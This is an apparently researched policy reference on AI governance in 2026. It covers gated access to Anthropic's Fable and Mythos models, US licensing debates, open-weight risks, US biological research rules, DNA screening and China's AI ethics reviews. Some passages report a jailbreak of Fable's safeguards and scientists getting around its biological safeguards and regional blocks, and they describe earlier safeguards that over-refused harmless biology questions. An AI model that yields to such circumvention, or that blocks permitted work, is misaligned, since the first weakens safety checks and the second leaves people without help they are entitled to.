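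Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, to the public on 9 June, less than three months after deciding that only a handful of organisations should have such a model (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). It launched Claude Mythos 5 alongside it for approved users.

The current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they use the same underlying model. Anyone with a suitable paid plan can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

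If someone asks Fable for code to exploit a software flaw, the safeguards should pass the request to an older, less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Many people whose harmless questions are flagged therefore get a useful answer instead of a refusal. Since September, users have been able to search for vulnerabilities with Fable, but the safeguards still redirect requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scans of compiled programs.

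The September versions give a rough idea of how much performance customers lose to the safeguards. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic thinks the safeguards probably reduced Fable's results, because weaker models completed some of the tasks. The November versions differed by less than one percentage point on a scientific benchmark, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the kind of work.

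### Who can use Mythos

Security professionals apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the following rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, to test them |
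| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a penetration-testing firm also needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

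Applicants also attest to their security. For Red Team Access, this includes background checks on staff and controls on outgoing network traffic. The programme's page mentions no inspections, so Anthropic apparently checks applicants' identities and records more closely than their account security. This could be a serious weakness, since a thief who took over a vetted tester's account would have the tester's access.

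Even for approved users, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference in every tier, and the biology safeguards stay on. It normally retains data to look for misuse, but some customers with a privacy exemption can use the programme without retention. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

The programme also takes some account of misuse by institutions with lawful access. In another version of the page, from October, Anthropic says it considers whether someone could compel an organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Yet the US government helps review applications for the most powerful tier. It may know more than Anthropic about a threat to the power grid, but it is hardly a neutral judge of how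 governments, including its own military and intelligence agencies, might use these tools.

Anthropic worked with the US government to develop the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which biologists can get access to Mythos. The first participants all came from US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more, including some abroad. Approved researchers get safeguards designed for professional research, and all other safeguards remain in place.

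OpenAI has similar arrangements, including a programme for security professionals called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who uses that programme, describes Anthropic's as similar. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is only for select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. For its Trusted Access Biology Program, OpenAI requires customers to guarantee that the information on their intake form is accurate, but this would do little to deter someone planning a biological attack.

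### The US government's role in 2026

*What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models before release. Lawfare, a legal publication, reported in October that this access could come up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly avoids creating a mandatory licence.

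Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, presumably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans at short notice.

The government acted because of a jailbreak that worked on Fable. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked that one technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no critical-severity jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. It may have meant the repaired version of Fable 5, or it may have considered the June jailbreak less serious than the government did.

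While Anthropic's models were still unavailable, the administration pressured OpenAI over GPT-5.6. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release the models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, as the intelligence firm Stratfor reports in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

### Is this licensing?

The think tank FAI argued that the supposedly voluntary order had set up an involuntary system of licensing or prior approval. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, another think tank, also calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best models for 19 days will probably ask the government before releasing its own, even if no law requires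 it.

The administration says AI should not be regulated (Axios' *AI+ Government*). It can point out that joining the framework is optional and that Congress has long let the government control exports. On this view, the action against Anthropic was more like a product recall, because the government found a fault in one product, and the company fixed it and put it back on sale.

That fairly describes what happened to Fable, but not what happened to GPT-5.6. When a government vets a model's first customers before the developer releases it more widely, it does much of what a licensing authority does. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, notes that the administration could not have required a permit without invoking a statute or getting a new law from Congress, and that courts would immediately block an attempt to require one without that authority. A request that a company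 feels unable to refuse is much harder to challenge in court.

Developers also lack the published criteria that a proper licensing system would give them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS). The White House announced its framework in August but declined to release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The government could publish its deadlines, the kinds of evidence it considers and a way to appeal without helping an attacker, though some secrecy about tests for dangerous abilities is reasonable.

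### Open-weight models

Neither a company nor a government can control access to a model that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, explains that people can also weaken such a model's safeguards by retraining it at little cost. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which don't have to follow Anthropic's verification rules.

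CFG uses Claude Opus 4 to illustrate the problem. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards against biological misuse. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight model R1, which anyone could download, was scoring higher on overall benchmarks. These benchmarks did not measure how much a model could help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous as Opus 4. But if it was, Anthropic's safeguards would have done little to stop a poisoner who knew about R1.

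Supporters of limiting access reply that even temporary limits are useful if defenders act while they last. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) makes this case for Project Glasswing, which gave organisations time to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise describes a brief "defender's window".

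If the gap is still less than a year and applies to hacking abilities, people could have an open-weight equivalent of April's Mythos Preview by spring 2027. Defenders would then have at most a year, which is enough time to repair a lot of important software if the people who run it install the updates. But some hospitals and factories use equipment that nobody updates any more.

The lead-time argument is weaker in biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured. Governments could use a year of lead time to improve disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders, but they would have to start early, and restricting access to a model doesn't by itself make them do so.

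Lead time also depends on what other developers release. CFG proposes that they open a model's weights only to the extent that they can show the model is safe. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in AI regulation. A British law could apply to companies that do business in Britain, but it could not recall weights that a foreign company had already published.

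For open-weight models, filtering the training data is more promising than access control, because users can't unlock a dangerous ability that the model never learned. Someone could still train the model on the missing material, but many would-be attackers lack the data and expertise to do this.

The objection is therefore a good reason to treat gating as temporary, but not to abandon it. The case for delaying GPT-2 was weak because there was little harm to prevent and little for defenders to repair. The case for delay is much stronger with Mythos, at least for software.

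### The cost to researchers and defenders

Gating immediately hinders legitimate users. Fable 5's first biology safeguards interrupted so many harmless questions that Anthropic replaced them within two months. The new ones activate about 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, but they still block dual-use work, including virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable would probably pass questions from the university group with the toxicity model to an older model, even if the group wanted help making its own release safer. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

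Independent security researchers have better options than independent biologists. A bug hunter with a passport and a paid plan can apply to use Mythos for defensive work and might get an answer in two days. But Red Team Access isn't open to individuals, so a freelance penetration tester has to join or set up a firm. Anthropic says high demand has pushed its reviews of firms' applications beyond the two-week target, a delay that criminals using open-weight models don't face.

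Large companies can usually produce the certificates and staff lists that these programmes require. A small charity, or a university in a poorer country, may have just as much to defend but nobody who can prepare an application. Anthropic has tried to help such groups in other ways. It uses Mythos in Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code and suggests repairs for a person to review. In August it also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. Both let people benefit from the model without using it directly, which seems a sensible compromise for anyone who mainly needs their software fixed.

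It is less useful to outside researchers who want to check Anthropic's claims about how dangerous Mythos is and how good its safeguards are, because they have to ask Anthropic for access. Rejected applicants to the Cyber Verification Program can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic's page mentions no independent appeal and gives no figures on refusals. Anthropic could publish how many applicants it turns away, by country and size of organisation, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

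## AI for chemistry and biology under US research rules

In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported that an AI model built to find medicines could also design poisons. Urbina's employer, the North Carolina drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, normally used toxicity predictions to avoid harmful molecules, but for this demonstration the team searched for them. In less than six hours, the model produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that some of the new ones would be more toxic. These were only predictions, so nobody knows how many of the new molecules would work or could be made.

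Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, runs a conference on how new science affects the weapons treaties, and it asked the researchers' company to speak about misuse. The team had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins but had not planned to study weapons. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote.

The team left details of the method out of the paper but let the peer reviewers see them. Spiez Laboratory approved the manuscript before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more details, according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, slides by the company's chief executive, Ekins. White House officials contacted the team the same month. US defence agencies and the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention then sent invitations, and the FBI telephoned. King's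 College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for drug discovery.

*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", adding that the world already has enough of them. This is a good objection to treating the number 40,000 as a measure of the danger, because a poisoner needs one substance that works and the means to make it, and a long list of untested candidates provides neither. But the demonstration also showed that experienced, well-meaning researchers had never considered how someone might misuse their work, so a safeguard that relies on researchers to report a danger would have missed this one. Ekins later asked whether the demonstration should have happened, and called for oversight of in silico research and a risk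 assessment before such work begins.

### Voluntary restraint by researchers

In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of voluntary commitments, with more than 90 initial signatories. They promised to assess the risks of their models, to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The DNA commitment is the easiest to check because laboratories have purchase records. But there is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and they apply only to researchers who signed.

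Some developers also leave sensitive data out of training. The training data for Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA, and for the open-weight version of the protein model ESM3 excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. This should make the models worse at designing the most dangerous things, but Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* points out that retraining can undo this if the weights are public.

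Gated access is the other main option. In 2023, Urbina and colleagues recommended waiting lists and interfaces that let developers control how people use a model. Developers can also restrict sensitive results. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, removes the details of safeguards from the public version of its database and shares them on request with people who have a legitimate interest.

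Restrictions can also affect legitimate users. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic found working scientists getting around its biological safeguards and regional blocks. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

### How many biological models have safeguards?

*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 biology AI models. Epoch AI has since examined 1,196 models released from about September 2024 onwards and found that 3.2% had any documented safeguard.

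Even that figure overstates how many specialised models have safeguards, because Epoch AI also counted frontier language models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of the frontier models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the specialised models, or roughly 17. About six of those 17 had filtered training data, and perhaps one filtered requests or answers during use. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release.

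These figures may undercount safeguards. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the data from papers, and its staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard but not most of the others. That would remove false positives but could leave some safeguards unnoticed. Developers may also have safeguards that they don't describe in print. Many of these models probably need none, since a tool that predicts whether a drug will dissolve is of little use to a terrorist. A more useful figure would cover only the models that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

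Still, the difference between 95% and 1.4% is too large for missed entries to explain. Companies develop the frontier language models and have written biological thresholds into their safety frameworks. Universities produce most of the specialised models, and no such framework covers them. Epoch AI found that 58% of all the models came with public code for running them, while only 3.8% were available solely through an interface that the developer controls.

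About one in five models was adapted from an existing model, and 58 were based on one family of protein models, ESM-2. The developers of a few popular base models could therefore influence many later models through their choice of training data.

### From the 2012 policy to the 2026 ban

The US government began reviewing dual-use biology research before it became concerned about AI. Its 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) required federal agencies to review work that involved both one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent easier to transmit. A 2014 policy gave research institutions duties as well, and 2017 guidance added a review of work on potential pandemic pathogens.

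In May 2024 the White House combined these rules and extended special reviews to more experiments, but the result was narrower than its earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen or toxin more harmful properties.

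Experts had mixed responses to the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter oversight, cautiously supported it, while others thought its wording could stop useful, fairly safe studies.

The replacement, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), is dated 20 July 2026 and was published eight days later. It drops the list of pathogens and can cover any biological agent if the research could lead to one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks such an outcome, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it. If the research could lead to such an outcome but meets none of these conditions, the policy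 calls it "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and agencies may fund it after a review.

### Attestation, review and audit

A researcher who wants federal money for work on a virus would go through the following steps:

1. **Attestation.** Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and signs a statement of the answer. The university attests that the answer is correct, and an official whom it has designated certifies the application.
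2. **Institutional review.** If the work is potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, a university committee of at least five people with relevant expertise helps the researcher weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, the committee and researcher write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming prohibited research.
3. **Independent review.** A single body serving all federal agencies recommends whether to fund the project, within 90 days where practicable. Urgent cases should take no more than 30. The agency makes the final decision.
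4. **Monitoring.** The university committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.
5. **Audit.** Each year the independent body may check a random selection of up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers stated that their work was not covered.

The review body is independent of the researcher and the university, but federal agencies set it up and government officials sit on it. Review is still more separate from funding than before, when agencies reviewed projects they wanted to fund.

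The audit could correct the main weakness of self-declaration, which is that nobody checks the projects researchers consider harmless. But 25% is a maximum, and the word "may" means the body could audit none. Even a small audit would probably deter people from lying, given the penalties. Finding honest mistakes would take a larger audit, since each unaudited project could contain a danger its researcher missed. Funding agencies also have to look for missed cases, but only among proposals they are considering for funding.

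Researchers must keep assessing their work after receiving a grant. If a project might meet the definition of prohibited research, they must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. This can happen even if a researcher failed to recognise the danger. Recipients must also confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which could expose them to a lawsuit for false claims.

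Few penalties described so far in this reference are as severe for a university as losing federal money for five years, which could end most of a medical school's research. Agencies may therefore hesitate to impose the full penalty on an institution, and may instead use it mainly as a threat or apply it to individual researchers.

### The exemption for computational work

The policy treats designing a biological agent differently from making one. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of novel agents, unless an "entity of concern" (a country, institution or person on a government list) is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes a plan to create or modify an agent that meets one of the definitions.

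A group with a federal grant could train a model like EVEScape to predict which mutations help a virus evade immunity, design variants on a computer, describe them in a paper and release the model. The policy allows all this as long as the project has no plan to make the variants and no entity of concern takes part. The lead researcher would presumably still have to sign an attestation, because the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, but would answer no.

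A year later, the group applies for money to make one of the variants and test whether existing antibodies stop it. The proposal now includes a plan to create an agent from in silico research. If the experiment has a substantial risk of producing a virus that evades immunity and could do serious harm to society, the government can't fund it. If the danger is only potential, the proposal goes to the university committee and then the independent body. The group might instead test a fragment that cannot cause infection, the kind of change the policy encourages researchers to consider.

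The same researchers designed the variant in both cases, but the government reviews the project only in the second. If a private company with no federal funding makes the variant from the published paper, the policy only "strongly encourages" it to do an equivalent review. A university that receives federal life-science money must report such privately funded work each year, but the policy does not ban the work.

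The wording also leaves unclear whether computational work needs a review. Potential gain-of-function research is not prohibited either, yet it needs a review, so "not prohibited" does not necessarily mean "exempt from review". The contrast in the text, however, suggests that computational work is outside the rules altogether. Guidance from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) doesn't settle the question. It tells researchers that such work is not prohibited solely because it involves modelling or designing biological agents, but makes an exception for work that "otherwise falls within the policy scope".

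The exception for entities of concern is stranger. Even a harmless model would lose the exemption if a researcher in a listed country helped to build it. An entirely American team could keep the exemption for a dangerous model and publish the weights, which anyone in the listed country could then download.

Chemistry is mostly outside the policy, which covers biological agents and toxins of biological origin. Urbina's team designed synthetic chemicals, so the 2026 rules would not have applied to its demonstration even without the computational exemption, although federal grants had helped pay for the company's software. Other laws prohibit making chemical weapons, but they do not require anyone to review a model that could design them. The rules would not cover Stanford's toxicity project either, and a funding panel considered its dangers only because Stanford had chosen to set up such a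 panel.

### Is the exemption a good idea?

An AI-generated design can't infect anyone while it exists only on a computer. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone has to make and test such a design to find out whether it has practical use, and that many designs may not be viable. Regulating the laboratory step also lets reviewers judge a particular experiment, whereas a review of a general model would have to consider everything people might do with it.

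A broad rule would create a lot of work for little benefit. The 1,196 models Epoch AI lists include hundreds that design proteins or drug molecules, and a 90-day review of each would delay useful research. It could also push that research to companies or other countries that the rule doesn't cover.

But the argument that danger begins in the laboratory holds only if somebody checks the laboratory. The policy relies on the people who make an agent applying for federal money, which a terrorist will not do. For an outsider, the most important step is the release of the model or the designs, which the exemption leaves unreviewed. Institutional review boards don't cover the release either, and very few specialised models come with safeguards.

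The policy is also inconsistent about information. It requires researchers to consider "informational" risks when they assess an experiment, and its definition of serious harm to society includes information hazards. If publishing the results of an experiment can be dangerous, publishing a model that predicts similar results can be too.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that a White House office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor AI in biology, including in silico research. The group could recommend a better rule, but the policy gives it no power over projects.

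Exempting most computational work seems right, but the exemption should not cover the few high-risk models that Hanke and colleagues want reviewed before anyone builds them. For these models, agencies could add a question about release to the existing attestation. This would add almost no work for other researchers, but it would miss models built without federal funding.

### DNA-synthesis screening as the next check

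Someone with a dangerous genetic sequence on a computer usually needs physical DNA to use it, and many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. These companies can check who the customer is, compare the order with sequences of concern, and ask questions or refuse the order if something looks wrong. This screening does not depend on who designed the sequence or how, so it is the most natural complement to the exemption.

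Companies began screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and to screening software that private firms developed a few years later. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed its screening rules. The executive order of May 2025 then directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

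The replacement took 18 months. In June 2026, before it was finished, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the groups that signed the request. On 5 November the White House issued the replacement, its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and tests.

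The government plans to phase in the policy over 340 days, until October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, but he criticised vague wording and worried that people could evade a rule that covers only sequences of 50 base pairs or more. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use and that researchers can alter DNA without ordering it.

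Another problem bearing on the exemption is that the policy binds only federally funded buyers, whom the July rules already cover. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says Congress could close this gap and that the text of a suitable law already exists. Esvelt hopes suppliers will find it simplest to screen every customer. Hopkins (2026) similarly argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that suppliers in other countries may adopt American standards to keep their access to the US market. This is plausible for large companies, but a supplier that caters to customers who dislike screening has a reason to avoid it.

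Current screening tools also might not detect some novel sequences designed by AI, according to NIST's view as reported by the Congressional Research Service. The exemption for computational work relies partly on screening to catch dangerous designs later, but screening may be worst at catching AI-designed sequences. NIST is working with outside partners on better tools. Until these exist, the government has a stronger case for reviewing the release of the riskiest models.

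DNA screening also does nothing to stop people from making poisons by chemical synthesis. The nearest equivalent for a model like Urbina's is for chemical suppliers to check their customers and orders, but the November policy does not cover those suppliers.

### What scientists think of the July policy

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the July policy replaces several "complex and subjective" policies with one clear standard and leaves basic research, vaccines and treatments alone.

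Many scientists find the new standard less clear than the old list. Lipsitch, who still favours tighter control, said the ways of carrying it out "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). For example, laboratories often adapt a virus to infect mice to test a vaccine. This alters the range of hosts the virus can infect, one of the seven outcomes. Whether the policy covers the work then depends on whether it could seriously harm society, and two reasonable committees might disagree about that.

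The penalties make the vagueness matter more, because a researcher who could lose five years of funding for failing to recognise a problem has a strong reason to report anything doubtful or choose another subject. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. The article also reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. That share suggests that agencies have been pausing research too broadly.

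The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects to the ban itself. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues for spending on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect, prevent and treat disease. Such spending would reduce the risk of an accident but do less to prevent misuse, because a safe laboratory can still publish a result that someone else uses to cause harm.

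These complaints are mostly that the policy is too strict with laboratory work, whereas critics of the computational exemption find it too lenient. The policy may restrict a tuberculosis laboratory too much while it does not cover a model that designs viruses. Both problems come partly from its focus on the type of work. A clearer test of how much a project adds to the danger could free some tuberculosis research from the restrictions and cover the riskiest models.

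### Extending the old rules to language models

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, the 2023 paper that proposed a test of large-scale harm, recommends applying the DURC approach to AI more directly by redefining its criteria for language models. Developers would then have to look for specific dangerous uses and plan how to reduce them, as biologists did under the earlier policies.

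This would give university researchers a familiar procedure, and it could carry real penalties if a funder adopted it. But the DURC rules relied on lists of pathogens and experiments, whereas a general-purpose model may help with many kinds of harm that its developers never studied. Reviewers would have to test what the model can do, which is much closer to how a company checks a model against a capability threshold than to the old biological review. A condition on federal research grants also would not cover the private companies that make the most capable language models.

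The United States has since abandoned the DURC policy and exempted most computational work from its successor, so an extension would probably need a new law. The Congressional Research Service says Congress has passed no broad regulation of AI in biology. One bill, S. 3952, would address unintended uses of AI in developing biological and chemical threats. In the June letter, AI executives asked for screening of DNA orders, which places most of the work on DNA suppliers and their customers.

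### Missing guidance

Much of this depends on guidance that federal agencies have yet to publish. One passage of the July policy gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027, but another gives them 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and Cobb's summary for scientific societies, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), both use the shorter deadline.

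No agency appears to have published final guidance by early December. On 4 December, UCLA still described its procedures as interim and said it might revise them once the agencies published their guidance. Universities have until 16 January to set up their committees and train researchers, so they may have to begin before they know exactly how to apply the definitions. UCLA has already planned its committee, which will meet when it has a case and at least once a year. It may handle some reviews by email.

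The guidance could settle whether computational projects need a review and what counts as involving an entity of concern. It could also set a minimum for the audit. Under the NIH notice, projects already on hold must wait for both this guidance and the independent review body, which agencies were supposed to establish by 18 October.

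## China's compulsory ethics committees for AI

China requires an ethics review for risky AI research regardless of who funds it, including work done entirely on a computer. The American biology rules depend heavily on federal funding and do not cover most computational research. China's industry ministry and nine other bodies adopted the current rules on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published them in early April. The rules are officially a trial version, but they took effect immediately.

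China's requirements for AI ethics committees build on general science ethics rules that have applied since December 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated these rules into English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). They cover experiments on people and animals, as well as other research that may endanger health, the environment or public order. The toxicity project would therefore need a review in China, although a US institutional review board would not review it because it has no human participants.

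### Who must have a committee

China's 2026 measures on AI ethics refer back to the 2023 rules, under which an institution working on AI needs an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. Neither set of rules defines "sensitive", so a company has some room to decide that it doesn't need a committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a translation of the 2026 measures, overstates the requirement when it says that every university, research institute and company developing AI must set up a committee.

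A committee has at least seven members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. It must include both men and women, and some people from outside the institution. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The institution pays for the committee and must let it work independently.

An institution that has no committee, or whose committee can't review a project competently, can use an outside review centre. Researchers who don't belong to any institution must use one. Provincial authorities and ministries can set up these centres within existing organisations and supervise them. A centre cannot carry out both the first and second reviews of the same project. The centres help small companies that would struggle to find seven suitable committee members, but a centre that depends on commissions may not want to become known for rejecting projects.

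### From application to decision

The lead researcher first judges whether the project poses an ethical risk. If it does, the researcher submits an application describing the algorithms, the sources of the data, the funding, the intended products and their expected users. The application also includes a risk assessment, a plan for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules. As with the American attestations, a researcher who doesn't notice a danger may not apply.

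The committee then chooses one of three procedures:

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | A meeting of at least five members | 30 days, with extensions for complex cases |
| Simplified | Risks no greater than those of daily life, small changes to an approved plan, or routine follow-up | At least two members | Set by the committee |
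| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee, with relevant specialists | Usually 72 hours |

If anyone in a simplified review objects, has doubts or disagrees with a colleague, the project moves to the general procedure. In an emergency review of a project that also needs outside experts, the committee should normally finish its part within 36 hours.

In a general review, members consider human wellbeing, fairness, whether people can control the system, transparency, accountability and privacy. Under the 2023 rules, two-thirds of those present must support a decision. They can approve the project, reject it or send it back for changes. The Chinese wording for the last option, in the text reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, is 修改后再审, "review again after modification", though Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification". Researchers therefore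 can't simply promise a change and begin, as some did at Stanford.

Applicants have three working days to appeal to the committee that turned them down. If their grounds are sufficient, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

The committee normally conducts a follow-up review of approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. This could catch dangers nobody foresaw. In August 2026, the science ministry published more specific guidance for AI in medical imaging. Reviewers should watch for a decline in a model's performance after launch, and researchers may not use synthetic data to avoid an ethics review, according to 刘 (2026), in *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究*.

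### Which projects need outside experts

Three kinds of development need a second review:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

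These are almost the same as the last three items on the 2023 list, so on paper AI developers have needed this second review since December 2023.

If a provincial university wanted to repeat the Zurich experiment on a Chinese discussion site, the researchers would tell their ethics committee how the bots chose posts, where the information about users came from and what they would do if someone was harmed. Because the experiment involves people, the 2023 rules on informed consent would also apply. The committee might tell the team to drop the invented identities and find a way to get consent. The team would then have to change the plan and submit it again, whereas the Zurich researchers could treat such advice as optional.

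If the committee was satisfied, the university would apply for an expert review to the provincial authority, or to its ministry if a ministry ran it directly. The authority would appoint at least five specialists in the field, and experts in subjects such as ethics and law. Nobody from the university's committee could take part. The panel would check whether the first review was lawful and reasonable, allowing for the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. It would normally reply within 30 days, and approval would need the votes of two-thirds of all its members.

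The university's committee would then make the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. The panel would effectively have a veto, because the 2023 rules make it a violation to carry out a listed project that hasn't passed the expert review. After approval, the university would have 30 days to enter the project in a national register. It would then report on the project every year, and the committee would normally review it at least every six months.

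The list omits some of the most obvious candidates for misuse, such as models that design toxic chemicals and AI agents that break into computers, unless they count as autonomous decision systems. The 2023 list does include synthesising new species that could seriously affect human health, but this is laboratory work. So the toxicity model would probably need review only by the university's own committee, while a chatbot that discusses politics could also need review by a panel of outside experts.

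### An exemption for regulated services

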